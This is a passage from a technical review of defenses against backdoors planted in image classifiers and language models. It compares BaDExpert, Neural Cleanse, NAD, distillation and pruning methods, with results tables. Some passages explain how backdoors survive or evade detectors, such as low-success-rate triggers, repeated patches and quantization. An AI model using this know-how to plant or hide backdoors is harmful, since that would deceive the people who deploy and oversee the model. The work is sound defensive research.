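The second term matters when the helper has kept part of the backdoor. Suppose the helper gave the triggered cat's "dog" label 0.30 and the expert gave it 0.99. The simple ratio would be about 0.30, so the image would pass. The second term would be 0.01/0.20 = 0.05, so the modified score would reject the image.

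Xie and colleagues derived this formula from where clean and triggered inputs fell on a plot of p_B and p_H. They illustrate it with the warping attack, on which the filter caught 97.5% of triggered inputs while rejecting under 1% of clean ones. A defender has no triggered inputs to plot, so she could not have derived the formula this way. But Xie and colleagues kept γ at 0.5 throughout their main experiments, so they did not refit the score to each trigger.

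The threshold is easier to set, because it depends only on clean inputs. In the main comparison, Xie and colleagues chose α for each network so that the filter rejected 1% of clean images. They suggest that practitioners score their own clean set and put the threshold at the lowest 1%. That probably rejects more than 1% of new images, because both the helper and the expert trained on the clean set. The helper is more confident on those images than on new ones and the expert is less confident, which raises their scores and therefore the threshold. Holding back part of the clean set to set the threshold would fix this, but would leave less data for training.

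### Results across attack families

The main comparison on CIFAR-10 covers 12 attacks and averages three runs of each. The table shows the ASR (%) remaining after Neural Cleanse, neural attention distillation (NAD) or BaDExpert was applied.

| Attack | No defense | Neural Cleanse | NAD | BaDExpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 100.0 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Patch (Trojan) | 99.9 | 1.3 | 4.7 | 8.4 |
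| Patches, clean-label | 99.9 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 10.6 |
| Patch, planted by fine-tuning | 100.0 | 0.9 | 10.1 | 7.0 |
| Patch, subnet replacement | 99.9 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Blended | 91.9 | 90.5 | 11.8 | 11.4 |
| Blended, planted by fine-tuning | 99.5 | 46.1 | 9.4 | 4.1 |
| Faint stripes, clean-label (SIG) | 82.7 | 86.5 | 5.8 | 1.6 |
| Warp (WaNet) | 93.7 | 81.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Reduced colour levels (BPP) | 99.8 | 33.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
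| Input-specific (Dynamic) | 99.1 | 6.7 | 22.4 | 16.3 |
| Input-specific (ISSBA) | 99.9 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Average ASR | 97.2 | 29.6 | 6.7 | 5.1 |
| Average loss of CA, in points | – | 0.4 | 7.2 | 0.9 |

In the first ten rows, Neural Cleanse nearly eliminates the five patch attacks but leaves an average ASR of about 68% on the five that alter the whole image, as expected from its penalty on mask size. It barely reduces the ASR of the blended, striped and warped triggers.

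The two input-specific attacks are exceptions. Neural Cleanse reduced their ASR to 6.7% and 1.7%, even though no single mask and pattern can reproduce their triggers. Xie and colleagues do not explain this. A likely reason is that the networks had also learned a compact shortcut to the target class, as Nguyen and Tran's first warping networks did, and that removing it also disabled the intended trigger.

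MOTH, another defense in the comparison, also reconstructs triggers but had nearly the opposite results. It left ASRs of 56.9% and 56.3% on the two input-specific attacks, but only 14.0% on warps and 1.9% on reduced colours. A defense's assumption about triggers therefore predicts only roughly which attacks it will miss.

Some of the averages also come from runs with very different results. For the attack that reduces colour levels, the ASR after Neural Cleanse averaged 33.8% over three runs with a standard deviation of 57.3, which is consistent with two runs near zero and one near 100%. Neural Cleanse does nothing unless it flags a class, so on a given network it tends to either remove the backdoor almost completely or leave it in place.

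BaDExpert's ASR ranges from 0.0% to 16.3%, a much narrower spread than Neural Cleanse's 0.5% to 90.5%. This is good evidence that BaDExpert works across the tested trigger types, at least on CIFAR-10. Its ASR advantage over NAD is small given BaDExpert's standard deviations of 6.5 points on the blended attack and 7.1 on the clean-label patches. The difference in clean accuracy is clearer, with NAD losing 7.2 points and BaDExpert 0.9. But BaDExpert gives no answer for the inputs it rejects, while NAD produces a network that labels every input.

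BaDExpert's AUROC averaged 99.0% over the 12 attacks, compared with 83.5% for SCALE-UP, the next best input detector. SCALE-UP multiplies an input's pixel values by several factors and checks whether the prediction stays the same, on the theory that a trigger's effect survives this better than ordinary content does. Its AUROC was 96.4% for the simple patch but 66.3% for warps. STRIP, which overlays other images on the input, scored 99.1% for the patch but 49.8%, about chance, for warps. Both methods rely on a trigger dominating whatever surrounds it, which a subtle distortion of the whole image does not do.

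The results carried over to other data and networks, though these tests covered fewer kinds of trigger. On GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, BaDExpert reduced the average ASR of seven attacks to 2.0% and lowered CA by 0.1 points. Compared with their results on CIFAR-10, NAD did far worse, with an average ASR of 23.2%, and Neural Cleanse did better, with 14.1%. Neural Cleanse also stopped the blended trigger that had defeated it on CIFAR-10, leaving an ASR of 6.9%.

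On ImageNet, BaDExpert kept the attack success rate (ASR) at or below 4.9% in five tests on three networks, including a vision transformer. Those tests used patches, blended triggers and subnet replacement, but no warps, clean-label attacks or input-specific triggers. On CIFAR-10, BaDExpert was also tested with two other networks. Its average AUROC over the eight attacks that worked on them was 98.3% for VGG-16 and 98.5% for MobileNetV2.

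### How much the expert adds to the helper

BaDExpert's consistent results across attacks could come from the helper rather than the extracted backdoor, because the score uses both. To separate their effects, Xie and colleagues replaced the helper with networks repaired by four existing defenses, then measured the average AUROC over the 12 attacks with and without the extracted backdoor.

| Defense that repaired the helper | Helper alone | Helper and expert |
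|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 58.6 | 96.3 |
| MOTH | 80.5 | 96.6 |
| Neural Cleanse | 88.6 | 98.7 |
| NAD | 97.0 | 98.8 |

Fine-pruning, which removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, makes a poor helper because it often leaves the backdoor in place. The helper then assigns higher confidence to triggered inputs than to clean ones, which reverses its ranking. On the patch attack, the helper alone had an AUROC of 10.1%, and adding the expert raised it to 100.0%, so the expert evidently contains information that this helper lacks. On Dynamic, an input-specific attack, adding the expert raised the AUROC only from 8.3% to 66.6%.

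With NAD as the helper, adding the extracted expert raises AUROC only slightly, from 97.0% to 98.8%. The gain is still worthwhile, because the detector wrongly ranks 1.2% of pairs of triggered and clean inputs instead of 3.0%. But a well-repaired network already performs almost evenly across the 12 attacks without any extraction, with a lowest AUROC of 92.6%. Most of the evenness in BaDExpert's results may therefore come from comparing the suspect network with a repaired copy, with the expert mainly guarding against a bad repair.

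For ISSBA, the other input-specific attack, adding the expert made detection worse with three of the four helpers. For example, the AUROC fell from 98.8% to 95.3% with Neural Cleanse and from 98.0% to 95.1% with NAD. Standard BaDExpert also had its lowest AUROC, 96.1%, on this attack. The expert's predictions are apparently less confident on these triggered inputs than on others. If so, fine-tuning on mislabelled data preserves some backdoors better than others, and the defense still depends somewhat on the type of trigger.

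The learning-rate tests also suggest that much of the defense's accuracy comes from the helper. Xie and colleagues varied the expert's rate from 0.00005 to 0.005 and found the AUROC fairly stable. At 0.001 it was still 99.9% for the patch and 95.2% for the blended trigger, although their unlearning curves show that this rate can erase the backdoor from the expert completely. An expert without a backdoor adds little to detection, so the helper probably accounts for much of that result. The defense therefore tolerates a poorly chosen rate, but a stable AUROC is weak evidence that the extraction succeeded.

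### The amount of clean data

The defender trains both networks on the clean set, and how much clean data is needed depends on the kind of trigger. With 100 clean images, ten per class, BaDExpert reached an AUROC of 99.9% against the patch but 72.9% against the blended trigger, where SCALE-UP reached 79.8% with the same data. BaDExpert's AUROC against the blended trigger rose to 91.2% with 200 images, 95.1% with 400 and 99.2% with 2,000.

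The helper seems to be the weak point. In a separate test on the blended attack with 200 to 1,800 clean images, the expert alone stayed at about 95% AUROC, while the helper alone fell below 90% with fewer than 1,000 images. At 200 images, the combined score was only 90 to 91%, so a defender with that little data would have done better using the expert alone. The defender could not easily know this, because measuring AUROC requires triggered inputs.

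BaDExpert thus needs no description of the trigger, but it does need enough clean data, and the amount differs between the two triggers that Xie and colleagues tried. They did not test warping or input-specific triggers with small clean sets. Finding more clean data is usually easier than guessing a trigger, since a defender can use the test images supplied with a model or take new photographs. Newer detectors are nonetheless designed to need less. *TED++* (2025) uses five clean images per class in its experiments.

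### Pass marks, thresholds and rare triggers

Xie and colleagues call a defense successful if it leaves an ASR below 20%. By that standard, BaDExpert succeeds against all 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 and NAD against 11. The difference comes from one attack, where the ASR was 22.4% with NAD and 16.3% with BaDExpert, a gap of about six points. With a limit of 10%, each defense would fail against three attacks.

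Researchers who design attacks use a different threshold. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) counts an attack as failed once a defense brings its ASR below 60%. One pruning defense in its tests cut the blended trigger's ASR from 100% to 58%, which counts as a failed attack under this rule even though the defense also failed under the 20% rule.

Using a fixed limit also assumes that the attacker wants a high ASR. In *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026), the attacker deliberately plants a backdoor that works only some of the time. Neural Cleanse, STRIP and two other detectors caught high-ASR patch and blended backdoors but classified the weakened versions as clean. If such a backdoor works on 15% of triggered inputs, it meets the 20% limit before anyone applies a defense, even though the attacker can try again with another image.

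Repeated attempts matter for BaDExpert too. If each triggered image has a 16.3% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker with ten images has an 83% chance of getting at least one through. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a single success lets the attacker do.

Differences in clean accuracy between detectors mostly reflect the thresholds researchers chose. Xie and colleagues set BaDExpert to reject 1% of clean inputs and STRIP to reject 10%, which accounts for most of the clean accuracy they lost (0.9 points for BaDExpert and 9.3 for STRIP). Rejecting more inputs also stops more attacks, which favoured STRIP, but the average attack success rate against it was still 48.7%.

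AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a deployed filter uses only one. The attack on which BaDExpert had its lowest AUROC, 96.1%, got through the filter only 1.1% of the time. The attack that got through most often, at 16.3%, had an AUROC of 99.1%. The two measures also used slightly different images, because Xie and colleagues added noise to the ones for AUROC. *SpecGuard* (2026), which presents a detector for language models, also notes that a detector with a high AUROC can still be hard to deploy because of its false alarms.

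False alarms make up a larger share of rejected inputs when triggers are rarer. Suppose 100 of 100,000 inputs carry a trigger. On average, BaDExpert cuts the ASR from 97.2% to 5.1%, so it catches about 95% of the attacks that would have worked, or roughly 95 inputs. It also rejects 1% of the 99,900 clean inputs, or 999. Only 8.7% of the 1,094 rejected inputs carry a trigger. If 10 of the 100,000 inputs carried one, the share would be 0.9%.

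This matters little if the system refuses rejected inputs automatically and turning away 1% of ordinary users is acceptable, but it matters much more if a person has to examine every rejected input. A defender also can't infer much from rejections about whether her network has a backdoor, because a clean network with the same threshold would reject about 1,000 inputs too.

A low ASR is also an incomplete measure of repair, because triggered inputs that no longer get the attacker's label may still get another wrong one. The problem is easier to see with language models. A LessWrong post, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, examines a backdoor that makes a model answer every triggered request with one fixed refusal. Subtracting a "backdoor vector" from the activations of Llama-2-7B-Chat lowered the ASR by 95%. However, most of the new answers were slightly reworded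 refusals, and the improvement was only 46% by a measure that counted good answers. BaDExpert has a similar limitation, since a driver whose camera sees a stop sign with a sticker on it gets no label at all.

### How researchers benchmark defenses

BaDExpert's evaluation is broad for its field. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses from nine leading conferences. Most of these papers test a defense on about three datasets, one to three types of network and one to five attacks. More than 73% use MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10, only about 20% use ImageNet, and about 58% consider an attacker who knows the defense. Xie and colleagues tested BaDExpert against 12 attacks on CIFAR-10. They also used ImageNet, several types of network and adaptive attacks, and they reported the defense's effect on a network with no backdoor, which most papers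 omit.

The choice of attacks matters more than their number, because testing ten attacks that share a weakness reveals little more than testing one. Abad and colleagues therefore recommend choosing attacks that hide in different places: in the image, in the network's internal features or in its weights. A warp, for example, is hard to see in the image but stands out in the features. Researchers most often test the patch and the blended trigger, both from 2017, and Abad and colleagues date the newest of the five most tested attacks to 2021. Only 9 of the 183 papers reported how well their attacks were hidden.

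Only about 5% of the papers report running time. BaDExpert roughly triples the computation per prediction because each input passes through three networks instead of one.

Benchmarks also tend to fix conditions that vary in practice, such as the balance of class sizes and the intensity of the attacker's training. CIFAR-10's classes are all the same size, but those of many real datasets are not. *RPP* (2026) reported that the detection rates of STRIP, SCALE-UP and a third input detector fell sharply as class sizes became more uneven. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) found that backdoors planted with more aggressive or more conservative training than usual were significantly harder for language-model detectors to detect.

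Compressing a network may also affect detection. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) reports that five defenses all failed on networks whose weights had been rounded to 8-bit integers, a common way to save memory, while the backdoors kept an ASR above 99%. However, only Neural Cleanse had detected any backdoors in the original networks, so detections across all five defenses fell from two in ten experiments to none.

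### An independent test of BaDExpert

Some later comparisons leave out BaDExpert, including those in *TED++*, which compares its detector with four others, and *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, which covers 17 defenses. Abad and colleagues did test it, along with 14 other defenses, against five attacks on four types of network. It performed much worse in their tests than in its original evaluation.

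On CIFAR-100, the average attack success rate (ASR) with BaDExpert was 66.8% when the attacker had poisoned 0.5% of the training data and 98.7% when the attacker had poisoned 20%. On ImageNet, it was between 57% and 69%. Without any defense, the attacks that worked had an average ASR of roughly 74% on each dataset. Abad and colleagues conclude that BaDExpert often preserves clean accuracy but fails to reduce ASR.

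The way Abad and colleagues calculate CA may explain part of the difference. With no attack, they report a CA of 82.4% for BaDExpert on CIFAR-100 and 78.7% on ImageNet, while their undefended networks average about 80% and 69%. Xie and colleagues count every rejected clean image as an error, so by their definitions a filter cannot raise CA. The increase could come from averaging over different networks, since Abad and colleagues leave out runs in which a defense failed to finish, or from measuring accuracy only on the inputs that the filter accepted.

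The meaning of Abad and colleagues' attack success rate (ASR) depends on whether they count the triggered inputs that the filter rejects. Suppose a filter rejects 950 of 1,000 triggered inputs and 49 of the remaining 50 reach the target class. The ASR is 4.9% if rejected inputs count as failed attacks and 98% if they are excluded. Abad and colleagues define ASR as backdoor activations divided by the triggered inputs fed to the model, which leaves open whether rejected inputs count. They write that the backdoors "remain active on the non-filtered samples" under two other defenses that filter data, which would fit excluding rejected inputs.

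Default settings may explain the rest. Abad and colleagues ran every defense with the default values in its published code, and they acknowledge that this probably made several look worse than they are. BaDExpert is sensitive to these defaults because the right learning rate for the expert varies widely between networks, and a default helper may not suit a new network either. The defaults hurt NAD even more, leaving a clean accuracy of 0.1% on ImageNet.

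A defender would notice a collapse like NAD's at once, but not that her expert had lost the backdoor. To learn whether Xie and colleagues' advice to bring the expert's CA to about 40% works on CIFAR-100, someone would have to repeat the test with the learning rate adjusted in this way and rejected inputs counted as failed attacks.

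## Producing a clean model by distillation and pruning

BaDExpert filters inputs but leaves the backdoor in the network. Other defenses change the weights to produce a network that can run without a filter. Some distill a student from the suspect network using data without triggers, in the hope that the student does not learn the backdoor. Others first isolate the backdoor, as extraction does, and use it to work out what to remove.

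### Distillation on clean data

A defender who distills a student s from the suspect network f on inputs D commonly minimises the average over D of the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(f(x) ‖ s(x)), which is zero when both networks give every class the same probability. If nothing in D carries the trigger, f behaves normally on all of D, and the loss doesn't compare the two networks on any triggered input. A student with the backdoor and a student without it can therefore reach the same loss. Whether the student has the backdoor then depends on its initial weights and on how it generalises beyond D.

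Whether distillation removes a backdoor can depend on the student's starting weights. In *BeDKD*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2025) used a backdoored text classifier as the teacher for ordinary distillation on clean texts. The students started as copies of the backdoored network, and nothing in the loss acted to remove the backdoor. Across six attacks, they kept an average attack success rate (ASR) of 92.9%.

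Neural attention distillation (NAD, 2021) also starts from the backdoored network, but its teacher is a copy fine-tuned on clean, labelled images. The defender trains the student to minimise

ℓ(s(x), y) + β · Σ_l ‖ a_l / ‖a_l‖ − b_l / ‖b_l‖ ‖

where ℓ is the classification loss, β is a weight, and a_l and b_l are the attention maps of the teacher and the student at layer l. An attention map comes from squaring a layer's activations and adding them up over its channels. This leaves one number for each position in the image, which is high where the layer responds strongly. The first term preserves the normal behaviour, and the second pulls the student's internal responses towards those of the fine-tuned teacher.

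This works only if fine-tuning has weakened the backdoor in the teacher, and it often fails to after a label-consistent attack. Pang, Sun and colleagues (2022) tested NAD on CIFAR-10 in *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* and found that it left an ASR of 52.7% against that attack and at most 5.1% against five others. Huo and Wolter (2025), in *NT-ML*, measured 44.9% against the same attack. Pang and colleagues suggest that when clean images are few, the altered images in this attack make it hard for fine-tuning to reconnect the target class with its normal features. NAD also did badly on traffic signs, with average ASRs of 31.8% and 25.1% in the two studies, much as Xie and colleagues had found.

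Pang and colleagues drop the labels and change the student's starting weights instead. The student begins as a copy of the suspect network, with a random share of the weights in each layer replaced by random values. In a ResNet-18, the share rises from 1% in the first layers to 27% in the last blocks. They chose this pattern after resetting one part of the network at a time. When they reset early layers, ordinary images no longer grouped by class, but triggered images stayed tied to the target class. Resetting a later part scattered the triggered images while ordinary images stayed grouped. The student then learns from the suspect network's output probabilities on clean images, which carry enough information to rebuild the normal behaviour.

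With 2,500 unlabelled images, this method cut the average attack success rate of six attacks on CIFAR-10 from 97.2% to 3.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.7% to 91.6%. The label-consistent attack's success rate fell to 1.8%. Each figure is an average over 14 backdoored networks with different target classes and random seeds, which makes it more reliable than most in this field. Warps were the hardest trigger to remove, with a remaining success rate of 9.9%, and doubling the number of images raised that to 16.7%.

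The method needs no description of the trigger, but the distillation data must contain nothing like it. Pang and colleagues tested this by distilling CIFAR-10 networks on images from other datasets. With traffic signs, the attack success rate (ASR) for warps was 83.9%. With Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small everyday photographs, it was 7.6% for warps but 61.8% for the blended trigger, which in these tests was random noise. They suggest that simple shapes such as circles and triangles evoke the network's response to warps, and that some photographs from the internet contain faint noise similar to the other triggers. Consistent with this, using more of these photographs raised the ASR for the blended, striped and warped triggers. Spreading a fixed number of images over more classes tended to lower it.

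A student model can inherit a backdoor whose trigger is a natural property of images. *INK* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2023) used an image's variance as the trigger, and the attack success rate stayed above 98% after distillation on trusted data.

### Distillation without data

If a defender has no suitable images, *DHBE* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2023) generates them. A generator G turns random numbers z into images on which the outputs of the suspect network and the student differ as much as possible, and the student is trained to match the suspect network on those images. As the student improves, G produces new images on which the outputs still differ. This compares the two networks over far more of the input space than a fixed set of photographs would, so the argument for why a student stays clean no longer applies. When Yan and colleagues ran this procedure on its own with many different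 patches, the student inherited the backdoor with an average ASR of about 50% and a maximum of 98%.

They therefore train a second generator, P, which produces small patches that change the student's output as much as possible. The student has to agree with the suspect network and also ignore the patches. The full objective, which the student minimises and the generators try to raise, is

E ‖ f(G(z)) − s(G(z)) ‖₁ + λ · E ‖ s(G(z)) − s(G(z) + P(z′)) ‖₁

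where E is an average over random inputs z and z′, ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute differences, and λ is 0.1. G is trained only on the first term and P only on the second.

The second term brings back the assumption that triggers are small. Yan and colleagues justify it by arguing that a trigger changes an image far less than the difference between two classes. They estimate that the closest two classes in CIFAR-10, cats and dogs, are 283 units apart, where one unit is a change in one colour value from its minimum to its maximum. Their generator makes 5-by-5-pixel patches in three colours, which can change an image by at most 75 units. But by their formula for overlaid images, a blend at 20% strength can change a CIFAR-10 image by up to 0.2 × 3,072, or 614 units. That is more than twice the distance between cats and dogs, so their argument does not cover such a blend.

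The main experiments use only patch triggers. Across three attacks and three patch sizes on CIFAR-10, the average ASR fell from 87.3% to 1.6% and CA fell from 95.0% to 94.3%. NAD reached an ASR of 3.6% on the same networks but lowered CA to 90.6%, even with 2,000 clean images. These results are good evidence that a defender can remove patch backdoors without any data, but they don't show whether the method works on blended or warped triggers.

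Yan and colleagues also found that a network with a low ASR can still respond to the trigger. They pasted the same patch into an image four times, once in each corner, and then nine times. On networks repaired with NAD, the average ASR rose from 3.6% with one patch to 40.1% with four and 62.2% with nine. On networks repaired with their own method, it stayed at or below 1.2%. An attacker who can repeat a trigger may therefore defeat a repair that passed the usual test. The studies of the other defenses described here did not test repeated triggers.

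### Isolating the backdoor during training

A defender who has the poisoned training set can look for the examples that caused the backdoor. Anti-backdoor learning (2021) sets aside the examples whose loss drops earliest in training. These are likely to contain the trigger, which is usually a simpler cue than the features of a cat or a truck. The method then runs gradient ascent on these examples so that the network unlearns the link between the trigger and the target class. The method requires control over training but no separate clean set.

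The signal is weak when the network does not learn the trigger unusually early. In tests by Li and colleagues on CIFAR-10, anti-backdoor learning left an average ASR of 10.9% against seven attacks, but close to 100% against three others. The triggers in those three were a single changed pixel, an adversarial perturbation, and a smooth pattern that closely matches the clean image. Average CA over all ten attacks was only 86.0%. Yige Li was lead author on both the method and these tests, so unfamiliarity with the method probably does not explain the results.

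Honeypot modules (2023) apply a similar idea to pretrained language models. The defender attaches a small classifier to the early layers, whose features are enough to recognise many triggers but carry little information about a text's meaning. The classifier learns the backdoor, and the defender trains the main network with less weight on the examples that the classifier fits easily. The classifier's signal should be weaker for triggers that consist of a writing style, because early layers represent style less directly than individual words.

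*Learning from Distinction* (2024) trains a small teacher network and a larger student on the same poisoned data, adjusting the weighting as training proceeds. A small network can learn a simple cue even when it lacks the capacity to learn everything that separates the ordinary classes, so what the teacher learns can help identify the backdoor. The method reduced ASR to 0.7% on CIFAR-10, 6.1% on traffic signs and 1.4% on a subset of ImageNet, with CA losses below 1, 3 and 1 points respectively. It relies on the trigger being easier to represent than the normal task, so the teacher would probably be less useful against triggers as complex as ordinary features, such as those that vary from image to image.

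Huo and Wolter's NT-ML uses the class that the suspect network ranks second. They first train a network on the poisoned data in the usual way. It classifies a dog with the trigger as "truck", the target class, but for the patch attack the true class was among its top two predictions more than 80% of the time. They then continue training to get a second network, using the first network's predictions without the class each image is labeled with in the dataset. Suppose the first network gives the triggered dog 0.97 for "truck", 0.02 for "dog" and 0.01 for everything else. With "truck" removed and the rest rescaled, "dog" gets 0.67, and the second network is trained on these rescaled values.

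This step weakens the backdoor rather than isolating it. Average ASR over six attacks on CIFAR-10 fell only from 94.4% to 78.3%. The loss compares only the remaining classes, so it never directly lowers the network's score for "truck" on the triggered dog. That probably explains why so much of the backdoor survives and why CA fell by only 1.5 points. The exception was the label-consistent attack, whose ASR fell from 100% to 45.9%.

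Huo and Wolter remove the rest with a clean set of about 2,500 images. The first network has the better CA and the second the weaker backdoor, so each learns from the other. Both train on the true labels. At the same time, the second network is trained to match the first one's output probabilities, and the first to match the second one's internal features at every layer. One-way distillation left the student with either a high ASR or a low CA, because it took on its teacher's weakness as well as its strength. With mutual learning, the average ASR fell to 3.3% and CA fell from 91.1% to 88.0%. The highest ASR was 9.0%, for the clean-label attack from *Narcissus*.

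On CIFAR-100, the attack success rate averaged 3.9% over five attacks, but clean accuracy fell by 5.3 points. Huo and Wolter chose the weights in their losses by measuring the attack success rate on CIFAR-10, which a real defender could not do. However, they then used the same weights on all three datasets.

Huo and Wolter also report how often the repaired network gives triggered images their correct label, which few other studies do. The average on CIFAR-10 was 74.3%, compared with 65.6% for NAD. For a trigger that imitates a reflection, it was only 43.7%, even though the ASR was 3.6%. They suggest that the reflection obscures the original picture.

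### Finding poisoned texts with an extracted backdoor

The method in *BeDKD* combines extraction with distillation. Wu and colleagues assume that the defender has a backdoored text classifier f, the poisoned training set and a small set of clean texts. They first extract a backdoor expert g, which they call a directional mapping module. It starts as a copy of f, and they train it on clean texts with wrong labels y′ to minimise

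α · ℓ(g(x), y′) + (1 − α) · [difference between g and f on x],  with α = 0.3.

The bracket compares the two networks' output probabilities and the activations of their last hidden layers. The first term makes g misclassify ordinary texts, while the second keeps g close to f so that this change does not also remove the backdoor.

They then run every training text through both networks and compute

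d(x) = (1/C) · Σ_c | f_c(x) − g_c(x) |

where C is the number of classes and f_c and g_c are the probabilities that the networks give to class c. A small d means that g still agrees with f, which marks the text as poisoned. For example, suppose f calls an ordinary review negative with probability 0.99 and g gives "negative" only 0.10. Then d is 0.89. For a triggered review, g might still give 0.97, so d is 0.02. Wu and colleagues use a threshold of 0.1, and a defender can choose one by checking how many clean texts it wrongly flags. The threshold has to change with the number of classes, however. Since each network's probabilities add up to 1, d can never exceed 2/C, and with more than 20 classes a threshold of 0.1 would flag every text.

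An ablation removed the second term of the loss to test whether text backdoors resist unlearning on their own. The detector then missed 62% of poisoned texts on average over six attacks, and 99.6% for the attack that uses text continued by a language model. So training on wrong labels alone damaged the backdoor as well as the normal behaviour, at least with 20 passes through the data. With both terms, the average fell to 21%. The detector then missed no texts with rare words or a fixed sentence as the trigger, but it missed 42% of those with a syntactic trigger and 50% of those with a poetic style.

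The defense can still work if the detector misses half the poisoned texts, because the next stage uses only 32 of them. False alarms matter more. For the style trigger, the detector wrongly flagged 1.5% of clean texts. If the attacker had poisoned 10% of the training set, about 79% of the flagged texts would be poisoned. If the attacker had poisoned 1%, only about 25% would be, and the defender would train mostly on clean texts. Wu and colleagues tested no share below 5%, where the defense still worked well.

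In the last stage, f is the teacher and a new copy of f is the student. On 320 clean texts per class, the student learns the true labels and imitates f. On the 32 suspected texts, the same loss is negated, which pushes the student away from both the attacker's label and f's response. Training alternates between the clean and suspected texts for 50 passes.

On SST-2, a set of film reviews, this reduced the average ASR from 96.0% to 1.8% and left CA nearly unchanged at 90.6%. The highest ASR was 4.9%, for the style trigger. On AG News, which has four topic classes, the average ASR was 0.8%. Without the extracted backdoor, fine-tuning alone left an average ASR of 66.5%, and fine-tuning with the help of the detector left 24.4%. The clean texts could come from a different source. On OLID, a set of offensive and inoffensive posts, the ASR was 1.0% with clean texts from a separate hate-speech dataset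 and 1.5% with texts written by GPT-4o.

The ASR on OLID seems too low, however. With ordinary clean data, the defense left an average ASR of 1.3% and a CA of 82.0%, so the network mislabelled 18% of ordinary posts. If the trigger simply no longer had any effect, the network should mislabel triggered posts about as often, and with two classes, each of those mistakes would count as a successful attack. Either nearly all the ordinary posts it mislabels belong to the target class, or the trigger now makes the network less likely to predict that class.

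The minus sign in the loss could easily have the second effect, because it rewards the student for moving away from the target class whenever the input contains the trigger. An attacker could then cause a post that belongs to the target class to be misclassified by adding the trigger to it. ASR would not reveal this, because it excludes inputs from the target class. Testing the repaired network on triggered posts from that class would show whether this happens.

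### Pruning the neurons that carry the backdoor

Pruning removes the backdoor by switching off neurons, so the defender has to identify the right ones. Older methods select neurons that stay inactive on clean images. Reconstructive neuron pruning (2023) instead makes the network unlearn its normal behaviour on a few clean images, then identifies the neurons that interfere with recovering it. Li and colleagues developed this into Recover-Pruning, the removal step of *Expose Before You Defend*. It starts from a network in which Clean Unlearning or a similar technique has already exposed the backdoor.

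Let θ_b be the weights of the exposed network, and give each of its n neurons a mask value between 0 and 1. The defender then solves

minimise over m in [0, 1]ⁿ:  ℓ( f(x; m ⊙ θ_b), y )

on clean images x with their true labels y, where m ⊙ θ_b means that each neuron's weights are multiplied by its mask value. All mask values start at 1 and cannot go higher, so the network can recover only by turning neurons down. The ones it turns down furthest are those that most hinder correct classification. In an exposed network, these should be the neurons that push towards the target class.

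Finally, the defender prunes neurons whose mask value is below a threshold. In the algorithm as Li and colleagues write it, she prunes them from the original network, where the normal behaviour is still intact. She raises the threshold until the loss of CA becomes unacceptable.

With 500 clean images, pruning the exposed networks left an average ASR of 1.4% over ten image attacks on CIFAR-10 and a CA of 91.4%. The highest ASR was 5.5%, for the input-specific attack Dynamic, and the ASR for warps was 2.0%. These results are strong across different trigger types, but exposure accounts for only part of the reduction in ASR. The same pruning step left an average ASR of 7.5% on networks that had not been exposed. About half of the improvement over that figure came from the patch attack, where the ASR fell from 30.7% to 0.4%.

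Exposure helped other repairs more. Ordinary fine-tuning left an average ASR of 38.3% on the original networks but 6.9% on the exposed ones. Zhu and colleagues had a similar result with SEAM. Li and colleagues think that recovery reuses the backdoor's neurons for ordinary classification, which would mean those neurons are not permanently separate from the normal task, but they say that the mechanism needs more study. Adding the same exposure to anti-backdoor learning reduced its average ASR from 37.6% to 10.7%, but the adversarial perturbation still succeeded 94.6% of the time.

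Exposure also improved trigger inversion. It reveals the likely target class, so Neural Cleanse needs to search only that class. On the original networks, its detection rate ranged from 10% to 90% depending on the attack. On the exposed networks, it was 100% for all ten attacks, including warps, even though the search still represents a trigger as a mask and a pattern. The search probably no longer has to reproduce the attacker's trigger, since exposure makes the network output the target class easily. STRIP's gain in average AUROC, reported earlier, was less consistent across attacks. AUROC was lowest for faint stripes (81.3%) and warps (83.4%), and it fell from 97.8% to 92.9% for the adversarial perturbation.

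Recover-Pruning was much less effective on text. Li and colleagues tested six attacks on BERT with four datasets, and the average attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 17.0% on Twitter posts to 24.1% on SST-2. On IMDB reviews it was 21.9%, barely below fine-tuning's 23.1%. On SST-2, part of the remaining ASR comes from ordinary mistakes, since the dataset has only two classes and the network mislabels about 11% of clean reviews.

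Ordinary classification errors cannot explain the highest ASRs. A syntactic trigger succeeded 43.0% of the time on Twitter, where CA was 93.0%. An attack that poisons the weights layer by layer still had an ASR of 38% to 41% on three of the four datasets. This attack spreads the backdoor through the network, which may leave no small group of neurons to prune.

### Comparing the methods

The table gives results on CIFAR-10 for images and SST-2 for text, in per cent.

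| Defense | What the defender needs | Attacks tested | Average ASR | Highest ASR | CA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD, tested by Pang and colleagues | Network, 2,500 labelled images | 6 | 11.3 | 52.7 (label-consistent) | 91.8 |
| Unlabelled distillation (Pang and colleagues) | Network, 2,500 unlabelled images | 6 | 3.7 | 9.9 (warp) | 91.6 |
| Data-free distillation (Yan and colleagues) | Network only | 3, all with patches | 1.6 | 4.5 (clean-label patch) | 94.3 |
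| Anti-backdoor learning, tested by Li and colleagues | Poisoned training set | 10 | 37.6 | 100.0 (adversarial perturbation) | 86.0 |
| NT-ML (Huo and Wolter) | Poisoned training set, 2,500 labelled images | 6 | 3.3 | 9.0 (Narcissus) | 88.0 |
| Recover-Pruning, images (Li and colleagues) | Network, 500 labelled images | 10 | 1.4 | 5.5 (input-specific) | 91.4 |
| BeDKD, text (Wu and colleagues) | Network, poisoned training set, 640 labelled texts | 6 | 1.8 | 4.9 (poetic style) | 90.6 |
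| Recover-Pruning, text (Li and colleagues) | Network, small labelled set | 6 | 24.1 | 41.5 (layer-by-layer poisoning) | 88.7 |

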